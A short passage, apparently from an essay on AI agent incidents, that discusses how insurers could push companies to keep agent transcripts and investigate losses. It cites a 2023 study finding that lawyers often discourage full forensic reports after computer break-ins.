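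Insurers might also demand investigations. Cyber insurance often pays for forensic specialists after a break-in, and an insurer that covered AI agents would want to know whether the same model was likely to cause another loss. It could refuse to cover companies that don't keep transcripts, or charge them more. Insurers could do this without a new law, and it would affect the many businesses that use agents as well as the few that develop them.

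The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found in 2023 that after a computer break-in, companies' lawyers often hire the forensic firm themselves and discourage it from writing a full report, because an opponent might obtain it in a lawsuit. Sometimes even the insurer doesn't see the findings. An insurer could make a written explanation a condition of payment, but a company that expects its customers to sue might prefer to forgo the payment.
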